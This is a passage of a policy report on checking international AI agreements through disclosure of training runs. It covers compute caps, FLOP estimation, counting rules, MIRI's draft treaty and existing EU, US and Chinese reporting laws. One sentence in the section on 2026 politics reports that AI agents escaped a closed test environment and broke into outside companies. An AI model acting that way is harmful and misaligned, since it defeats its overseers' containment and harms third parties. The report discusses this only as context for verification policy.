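# Checking international AI agreements through mandatory disclosure of training runs, and what disclosure cannot show

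## What an agreement would limit, and what a disclosure can prove

An international AI agreement is a commitment between states, or between the companies that build the largest models, to restrict how they develop AI. One way to police such a commitment is through a disclosure regime, which sets binding rules on what each party must declare about its chips, data centres and training runs, when, and to whom. If every developer has to report the computations that produce its models, rivals and governments can compare the reports with the agreed limit. How much that comparison proves depends on what the agreement limits and whether anyone can test the reports.

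### How developers make and use a model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. A training run is one continuous computation that sets or changes those numbers. Chips pass examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference. They repeat this many times, often for weeks. In the first large run, the examples are mostly text and the target is the next fragment of that text. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model.

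The first run produces a model that can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so developers follow it with post-training, a series of further runs on the same weights. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model on sale is therefore the result of a series of runs, and a developer can start a new series from any saved copy. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, whether for customers or inside the company.

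In practice a company does all of this at once, on much the same chips. While customers use the current model, researchers train the next one and run many small experiments to learn which methods are worth using in a large run. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats training, experiments and the running of AI models for research as parts of a single research budget. Training and inference also overlap. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference, because the model has to produce its attempts before a grader can score them, and developers use finished models to write practice material for later ones. A chip running inference might therefore be serving a customer or doing part of the work of a training run.

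### What the agreement could limit

The simplest limit is a cap on the total computation used in a single training run, usually counted in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cites a 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a treaty with a global compute cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, went further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict both the scale of training and the research they consider dangerous.

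A cap on each training run works only if inspectors can tell where one run stops and another starts. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers can already train a leading model across several data centres. An inspector who finds two medium-sized computations at different places and times has to establish whether both were part of training the same model.

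An approval rule requires a developer to ask permission before training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which a developer notifies its own government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the chip supplier confirms the notice before granting access to the chips. This registration could develop into a licensing requirement. The scheme depends on the supplier's check, but a developer that owns its data centres has no outside supplier to perform it. The board also concedes that developers can avoid some hardware checks by renting capacity in other jurisdictions.

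A cap on research compute limits the total a company uses for research, whatever the size of its individual runs. The AI Futures Project would impose it by requiring each company to devote minimum shares of its compute to other uses, perhaps 70 percent to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research whose code and results it must publish, with some exceptions. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. In modelling the rule, the group assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent would. A company could get around the rule by selling inference to a friendly customer, who would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on data produced by customers' use of their models.

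Other proposals restrict what developers do after a training run rather than the run itself. Under a waiting period, a developer may finish a model but may not use it for AI research until some time has passed. The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic voluntarily began with 14 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. To check compliance, someone has to know when training ended and how the company used the model afterwards, which requires information about inference as well as training.

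The AI Futures Project would implement a temporary halt by raising the minimum share for outside customers to 100 percent, so that any chip not serving them stands idle. A company could still stockpile training data beforehand for use when the halt ends. The group thinks a credible halt between countries, if made without preparation, might require each side to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. That would be a large sacrifice, and it reflects how hard it is to show that something is not happening inside a running data centre.

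Some limits can't naturally be expressed in terms of compute. IFP, a think tank, frames pacing (deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability arrives) as an if-then rule under which developers shift resources to other uses if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. The AI Futures Project sees a ceiling on assessed risk as the ideal, such as less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A list of training runs doesn't include a risk estimate, so an assessor whom both sides accept has to produce one.

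### Why each side wants proof

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this standard model from game theory. Suppose two rivals would both rather slow down together than race. Each would gain more by racing while the other slowed, and its worst fear is slowing alone. Racing then looks like the better choice whatever the other does, so both race. A promise to slow down does not change this, because either rival can break it without penalty as long as nobody notices.

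Harack and colleagues argue that states will often refuse to bind themselves unless their counterparts are bound too, and that an agreement will probably change little if nobody can detect violations. They plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that will break the rules unless it might get caught. Honest parties also want to be able to prove their compliance. If a state slows down but its rival cannot tell, the rival will assume it has not and keep racing, so the state gets nothing in return.

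How much a party could gain by cheating depends on the gap between the parties and on how strict the limit is. The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at about four to eight months in August 2026, and estimated that China would need around a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much Chinese progress draws on American models and methods. By those estimates, a violation that stayed hidden for a year could erase the lead, so proof that arrives after two years is of little use. A milder limit reduces the incentive to cheat. Amodei, whose plan ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises, argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage, and compared such a speed limit to Cold War caps on missile numbers. The comparison only partly supports his case, because a small excess over a mild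 limit is less valuable but probably also harder to detect.

The prisoner's dilemma may overstate the need for reciprocity. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States would benefit from slowing down for a while even if it did so alone, since Chinese developers would then have weaker American models to imitate or steal, and China might choose to follow. But the group expects a unilateral slowdown to gain a year or so at most. It thinks international agreements could gain years, possibly decades, but these require verification between rivals.

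### The politics of 2026

Until recently this was mostly a subject for researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios lists the incident among the causes of the new interest in a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, came out a week later. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it does not ask for an immediate slowdown. It says the world lacks the means to carry one out, while every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

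Two companies briefly paused some training that summer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after security incidents, and that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Both pauses became public through the companies' own announcements, but a rival deciding whether to pause too would need stronger evidence. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all the leading laboratories to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

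In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that same month, Amodei (2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He called the evaluators the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable, and warned that compliance would be difficult to verify in the last step. By pacing he does not mean stopping AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a halt both infeasible and undesirable, and outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves AI.

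Governments have made less progress with each other. The same November essay welcomes steps the White House took in September towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline lets one government tell another that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't let either find out what the other is training.

### Declaring, reporting and verifying

A declaration is a formal statement by a company or state about its own chips, data centres or training runs. In verification, someone else checks that statement, but sources define the term differently. Harack and colleagues define it as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance, which includes activities that others call reporting or monitoring, though they concentrate on the more robust methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board separates reporting from verification more sharply and holds that self-reporting does not replace outside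 oversight. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* contrasts provable claims with trust in "assertions and documentation". Its examples of claims worth proving include that certain chips perform only inference, and that training follows code and data the parties have agreed on. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

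Declarations are still useful because they give verifiers specific claims to test. A party that hides a project must also either file a false declaration or fail to file one, and a treaty can treat either as a breach in itself.

A declaration can be public or confidential. Journalists, competitors and foreign intelligence services can all read a published record, and any of them may notice an error. A confidential report goes to a regulator, an inspectorate or a treaty partner, who can ask for far more detail because fewer people will see it, but everyone else then has to trust the recipient. The choice affects what developers will agree to disclose, since details of a training run may reveal algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer get more capability from the same compute.

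### Correct, complete and relevant

Disclosure can fail even when everything declared is true. Suppose two states agree that neither will allow a training run larger than 10²⁶ FLOP. One of them accurately declares four runs for the year, of 2, 3, 5 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors from the other state examine the records, repeat sampled pieces of the computations and get matching results. But a fifth run, in an undeclared data centre, reaches 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the limit.

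The inspectors now know whether what the state declared is true (correctness), but not whether it declared everything it had to (completeness). More sampling would not help, because every sample comes from the four declared runs. To find the fifth, they need evidence from outside the declaration, such as satellite images, intelligence or records of chip sales. Harack and colleagues leave this task to the methods a state can use without the other's cooperation, and name undeclared sites as the kind of violation those methods should deter.

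Without the fifth run, the declaration would be true and complete, and the state would have kept to the letter of the agreement. It might still not have slowed down, so the declaration must also be checked for relevance, meaning whether what it covers matters for the limit and the limit's purpose. The four runs could be successive stages in the training of one model. Together they come to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model would have received almost twice the capped amount although no single run broke the cap. Or the runs could be unrelated, but the developer could have found a method that gets twice the capability from the same compute. Harack and colleagues assume for planning purposes that such progress may be rapid.

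The answer also depends on the limit. If the two states had agreed on a waiting period instead, the sizes of the four runs would hardly matter. The inspectors would need the date each run ended and evidence of what the state's researchers did with each model in the following months.

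## What a declaration of a training run must contain

A developer settles some facts about a training run weeks before it starts, learns others during the run, and can report the rest only when it is over, so one declaration per run is not enough. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends three. The developer would send a first notice once it has decided how many chips the run will get, typically three to four weeks before training, then a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final. The study's recommendations were meant for the EU's AI Act, but the first notice matters even more in a treaty, because a rival that learns of a run only afterwards cannot object before it starts.

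### Before the run

The developer's first notice gives the purpose of the run, its planned dates, the site, the number and type of chips, and the planned FLOP. It should also identify the weights the run starts from, so that inspectors can recognise successive stages of one model.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, begins with a promise that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to give trusted governments details too sensitive to publish. Belfield lists eight things a company could share before a large run:

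- the expected start and end dates
- the expected FLOP
- a description of the training data, for example whether it includes biological sequences
- the expected capability of the model and the risks that come with it
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- the location, owner, energy source and capacity of the computing cluster
- physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures
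- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

For most of these items, Belfield weighs the public benefit of disclosure against commercial sensitivity, since competitors could infer costs and release plans from dates and FLOP, but does not say which should prevail. Belfield gives firmer advice on security, which is to tell the public only whether a company considers its protection adequate and to give the home government the details. Belfield sees little reason to keep the testers' names secret, and expects little extra paperwork because a company already needs all this information to plan the run.

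Four of the items can also be checked against one another. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute, data and model performance, imply that duration, FLOP, dataset size and expected capability should be in proportion. Belfield suggests that a good fit gives outsiders confidence in each figure and that a bad fit should prompt questions. This check works well against careless mistakes but less well against deliberate lies, because a developer who halves the declared FLOP can adjust the other three figures to match.

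Belfield's list is meant to help governments prepare for a new model, and it leaves out the training code and the number of parameters. Proposals for verifying treaties would require much more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips would confidentially declare model weights, training and usage data, training code, and whatever else the checks require, such as intermediate results and hardware utilisation. The code specifies the computation, so an inspector who also has the data and the starting weights can repeat part of the run, rather than only judging whether the declared dates and totals are plausible.

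*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a plan that the developer would submit as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An international body would approve or reject it. The developer would probably commit to an architecture, particular training and test data, and the filters and uses of the finished product. A plan this detailed requires many earlier experiments, so the declared run is only part of the work behind the model.

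### During the run and after it

While a run is under way, the most useful items to declare are checkpoints, the loss curve and any change of plan. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Developers already save checkpoints regularly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A dated series of checkpoints provides a record of how the declared starting weights became the finished model.

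The loss curve plots the model's error against the amount of data it has processed. It normally falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. A sudden break may mean that the developer changed the data, restarted from an earlier checkpoint or switched to a different model. The curve takes almost no effort to submit and reveals far less than the weights do, but a developer can easily fabricate it if nobody can compare it with the checkpoints.

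Training plans change for ordinary reasons. Chips fail, researchers adjust the data mix, and developers extend runs that are going well. Extending a 90-day run by 30 days on the same chips uses about a third more compute than declared. The disclosure rules have to specify which changes a developer may make and report later, and which require a new declaration.

The final report replaces forecasts with measurements. It contains the FLOP actually used, the data the model processed, the test results, and the location of the weights. To support the FLOP figure, Erben and colleagues want developers to keep five kinds of record available to the regulator: the cluster used in each phase of training, its measured efficiency, the estimation method and its assumptions, the duration, and the architecture. These records do not show what happened to the model after training, so a treaty must separately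 require disclosure of who holds copies of the weights and whether the developer has released them, used them in its own research, or started another training run from them.

Which of these items a treaty needs depends on what it limits.

| Limit | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each training run | Starting weights, chips, site, planned FLOP | Checkpoints, extensions, added chips | Final FLOP, parameters, tokens processed, later runs on the same weights |
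| Approval before training | Purpose, code, data, architecture, expected capability | Departures from the approved plan | Test results to compare with the forecast |
| Cap on research compute | Planned FLOP and the budget it belongs to | Chip-hours used so far | Total FLOP, including failed runs and data generation |
| Waiting period before use | Planned end date | Date of each usable checkpoint | End date, holders of the weights, internal uses |
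| Temporary halt | Unfinished runs and their latest checkpoints | Evidence that the chips have stopped training | Conditions for restarting |
| Ceiling on risk | Expected capability, planned tests | Test results from checkpoints | Final test results, tools and safeguards in use |

Checking a cap on research compute requires the most information beyond the declaration. Most research does not take the form of a large run, so inspectors need reports on all compute use. A waiting period is hard to check from the official end date alone, because an unfinished model may already be good enough to help with research. A developer could begin using a late checkpoint weeks before that date, so the table lists the date of each usable checkpoint.

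### Two ways to compute the size of a run

An inspector can calculate the FLOP of a run from the model or from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) gives a formula for each method in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* and lets companies use either.

The formula based on the model is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

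The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters. If a model has 1 trillion parameters and 50 billion are active per token, using the wrong number changes the result by a factor of 20, so a declaration should give both. It should also distinguish the number of tokens in the dataset from the number the model processes during training. In one of the Commission's examples, a model goes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

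The formula based on the hardware is

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and Erben and colleagues report that utilisation is usually 20 to 60 percent for large models. Peak speed depends on the number format. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its format, so a declaration that omits the format leaves the total uncertain by a factor of about two.

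Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The hardware formula gives

100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The developer also declares a dense model with 1 trillion parameters and 52 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10¹² × 5.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The two descriptions match. If the developer had declared only 26 trillion tokens, the second formula would give 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and half of the computation attributed to the chips would be unexplained.

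The discrepancy could have several innocent explanations. The dataset may contain 26 trillion tokens, and the developer may have trained on it twice. Utilisation may have been 20 percent, or the chips may have stood idle for half the period. Developers also often repeat part of the calculation to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the compute from six operations per parameter and token to eight, which could explain a third more compute but not twice as much. But the developer may instead have understated the number of tokens, or used half the chips to train something else. The missing 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough to train a second model of the same size on the same amount of data. To choose between these explanations, an inspector needs the utilisation records and the number of passes over the data.

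A factor-of-two difference between two estimates is suspicious but not conclusive. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Outside analysts made those estimates, and a developer with its own logs should do better. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, so two honest estimates can differ by a factor of almost 1.9 if one is 30 percent too high and the other 30 percent too low.

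Erben and colleagues would require both calculations and use their geometric mean to decide whether a model crosses a threshold. In the example with 26 trillion tokens, that mean is 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a cap of 2.5 × 10²⁶, a developer who really used 3.1 × 10²⁶ could therefore appear to comply by declaring half its tokens. Erben and colleagues also recommend a closer look when the two estimates differ widely, which is a better use of the second estimate in a treaty. A cautious rule would apply the cap to the higher estimate until the developer explains the difference.

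### Which computations count

Both formulas give the size of a computation, but they don't determine which computations count toward a model's total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for this, and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, which produces the base model, and leave out trial runs and all post-training.

The companies have proposed rules of their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute reflects a consensus among several leading developers and sets out seven principles:

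1. Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format.
2. Developers may calculate from the architecture or from chip time, depending on the precision they need.
3. Calculations repeated only to save memory do not count.
4. Discarded versions and branches of a model do not count.
5. Separately trained models count as one model only if the developer has combined them and trained the result together.
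6. Approximations are acceptable if they change the total by less than 5 percent.
7. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer reports only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

The first three mostly make figures comparable. The last is convenient for a regulator who wants to know the most a company's models can do, but it suits a treaty badly. Under a waiting period, an unreported second-best variant could be doing research while the best one is held back. The Forum's 5 percent is also much stricter than the Commission's 30 percent, and than the suggestion by Erben and colleagues that minor operations need not be tracked in detail if together they make up less than 20 percent of the total. For a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 percent is about 6 × 10²⁵, itself a large training run. Such margins do little harm in a law that sorts models by factors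 of ten, but under a treaty cap, parties would be tempted to use the whole margin.

The rules differ most over synthetic data, the training material that developers produce with AI models. The European Commission counts the compute spent on generating it if the data are not publicly accessible. Discarded samples are included, so if a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. A developer can remove this compute from its total by publishing the dataset. Erben and colleagues would exclude data that other models could reuse, partly because a company that buys such data should not appear to use less compute than one that makes its own. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with policy staff at Google DeepMind, puts the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model at about 25 percent of its pre-training compute and calls this a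 relatively extreme case.

Distillation is training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The compute behind the student includes its own training, the teacher's training, and the teacher's production of outputs to imitate. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The Commission leaves out the teacher's training. There is a good reason for this, since one teacher can serve dozens of students, and including its training in each student's total would count the same FLOP dozens of times. But a state that had trained a very large model before a treaty came into force could then keep producing strong small models under the cap. Naming the teacher in the declaration would at least show where this is happening, whether or not the teacher's compute counts.

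The attempts a model makes in reinforcement learning, known as rollouts, can take far more computation than the updates that follow. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) estimates both with the standard approximation of two operations per parameter for each token the model generates and six for each token used in an update. If the model generates ten tokens for every one it learns from, the rollouts take 20 operations per parameter and the update takes six, so a count limited to updates would miss more than three quarters of the work. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, such a count would miss nearly all of the work. The system used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and 10¹¹ to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. They would count both, because the moves were tailored to the model as it stood at that moment and would have been much less useful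 for training another. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data also supports counting both, but it does not require developers to count the training of reward models, the separate models that often score the rollouts.

Failed runs are easier to define, but it is harder to decide whether to include them. The Frontier Model Forum, the Commission and Erben and colleagues all leave most of them out, since a discarded branch contributes nothing to the final weights. Developers still learn from failed runs, but the Commission explicitly exempts compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". Leaving failed runs out makes sense if the aim is to estimate what one model can do, but not if the treaty is supposed to slow research, because much of research consists of learning which methods fail.

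Reporting failures separately is feasible, at least on a small scale. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discloses about 61,000 H100-hours of experiments. Its breakdown of the original 48,000 includes roughly 1,000 for failed runs, calibration and pilots. Another 3,500 hours went on generating tasks and training environments, along with about $2,800 for using other companies' models. That cost is in dollars because customers usually can't know how much compute a purchased answer required, so a treaty would have to require the seller to report it.

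Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging their weights. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the merged weights. Erben and colleagues add that if two of the models were trained from the same base, the base's compute is counted only once. With a base of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and two branches of 1 × 10²⁵ each, the total is 8 × 10²⁵, whereas adding the totals for the two models would give 14 × 10²⁵. The inspector can calculate this correctly only if developers declare which weights each run started from.

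These choices can determine whether a developer has complied. Suppose the 1-trillion-parameter model was also trained with reinforcement learning, and that an older model wrote some of its training data, which the developer kept private. The amounts below are invented, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Computation | Amount | Final pre-training run only | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
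| Pre-training | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Writing reusable synthetic data | 0.8 | – | – | 0.8 |
| Training the older model | 4.0 | – | – | – |
| Failed runs | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **9.7** | **3.1** | **4.4** | **5.2** |

Under a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer complies by the first two counts and breaks the agreement by the third, though all three are honest. A treaty could avoid some of the dispute by requiring developers to report every line of such a table and specifying separately which lines count towards the cap. If training methods changed, the parties could then change which lines count without reconstructing old records. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition gives developers a reason to move compute into whatever it leaves out. Itemised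 declarations would at least make such a move visible.

### The reporting article in MIRI's draft treaty

The fullest treaty text is the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its definition of a training run covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play.

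Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit for post-training is 10²³ FLOP, which also applies to any further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them with openly released weights. A treaty can't recall those weights, but it can forbid substantial improvements to them. Permitted runs above 10²² FLOP must be reported before they begin, and smaller runs need neither a report nor approval.

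The declaration goes to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Agency staff examine the data under supervision, with safeguards against copying and a log of who has looked at what. If they don't get enough access, the agency may refuse the run. The agency also approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during training, and the developer reports each one when it happens. The agency receives checkpoints and the final model on request, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour.

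A training run needs approval from the United States and China as well as the agency. Inspectors representing both countries must be on site and consent in writing before training starts, and either side may refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Article IV sets no deadline or required grounds for their decision, so each country could delay the other's permitted work indefinitely. A shorter version of the article on the website If Anyone Builds It has no such veto. Under that version, a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period by giving notice, and a state can appeal against excessive delay. The shorter version also keeps declarations confidential unless the agency finds a violation, while the longer one has the agency share information about declared runs with the United States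 and China so that they can check for themselves.

MIRI's thresholds are very low for large developers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the first threshold in about four minutes and the second in seven hours. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the scale of leading models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They would rather limit capability directly, but argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

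The draft handles disputes over how to count compute mostly by restricting the methods a run may use. It counts the FLOPs used in training and post-training but has no rule for compute that goes into synthetic data or a teacher model. However, its list of approved methods covers data generation as well as training algorithms, so inspectors could reject a run of any size that relied on a forbidden form of distillation.

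That protection begins only at 10²² FLOP, and Article IV has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights, so a developer could split a prohibited run into a long series of small ones and report none of them. Small experiments would also go unreported. At 40 percent utilisation, the 61,000 H100-hours in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* come to almost 9 × 10²² FLOP, or almost nine times the reporting threshold. But the largest group of experiments consisted of more than 300 runs that averaged about 100 H100-hours, or 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, each, and runs of that size would not have to be reported. MIRI's draft relies on its ban on dangerous research to cover such experiments, and inspectors would have to enforce that ban by other means, such as interviews and whistleblowers.

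## Reporting duties already in law, and how companies have met them

No treaty like MIRI's is in force, but governments in Europe, the United States and China already require developers to report some information about their models. Legislators wrote these rules mainly to protect the public from risky products, so they leave out much of what a rival state would want to know. They still provide the best evidence so far of how companies respond to mandatory disclosure.

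### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language or turn text into images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must keep technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

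Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which adds duties on testing, security and incident reporting. The threshold applies to all the compute used to train the model, so a developer can't stay under it by splitting training into a series of runs, as it could under MIRI's Article IV. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated. The European Commission lists the threshold as under review.

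Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP or the provider learns that it will. The second date matters more because the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would cross the threshold in less than three days, so a notice counted from the crossing could arrive when the run was well advanced. If developers settle the number of chips three to four weeks before a run, as Erben and colleagues estimate, the Commission should hear of the run a week or two before it starts. The notice only determines which duties apply to the model, and the Commission can't use Article 52 to stop the run.

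The technical documentation comes closest to a treaty declaration. Annex XI requires it to state the architecture, the number of parameters, the type, origin and amount of training data, the FLOP used, the training time and the energy consumed. An official could estimate the compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, then compare this with the declared total. The annex does not expressly require the number of chips, their location or the weights the run started from, so the official would have to ask for more information to estimate the compute from the hardware. Under Article 53, the provider hands over the documentation only when the Commission's AI Office or a national authority requests it, and the recipient must keep it confidential.

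The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for testing and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, though it says it still prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

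### American rules, past and present

The United States briefly had a reporting requirement much better suited to a treaty. It applied to training itself, whether or not a product followed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department about planned and ongoing training above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report who owned and held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. In 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

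State laws now impose some reporting duties. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in the legal database AGORA (2025). When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report listing the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

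None of those items concerns the training run. Whether the law applies depends on the amount of compute, but the developer never has to state that amount, so some reformers want to add compute reports. SB 53 does cover a developer's internal use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

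Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The original bill applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final text adopts California's definition instead. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

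Both state laws face federal pressure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Because a court or Congress might soon end the reporting requirements, a foreign government could hardly rely on them when deciding whether to restrain its own AI development.

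### Chinese filing rules

China regulates public generative AI services rather than training runs. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. During an inspection, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. The measures set no compute threshold and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model for its own research without filing anything under them.

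| Rule | Size that triggers it | Main reports | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP | Summary of training content; documentation on request | Public; AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks; serious incidents | European Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
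| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Release report; risks of internal use; incidents | Public; Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Disclosures, risk documents, incidents | Public; state authorities | In force from January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | None | Security assessment, algorithm filing | Chinese regulators | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Planned and ongoing training, weights, clusters | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |

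### Who has filed the European summary

The EU's public summary of training content is a good test of compliance because anyone can look for it. It is also easy to write. Maynard explains in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a provider ticks one of three size bands for each kind of data, describes the content in general terms, and answers yes or no to questions such as whether it used synthetic data or data from its users.

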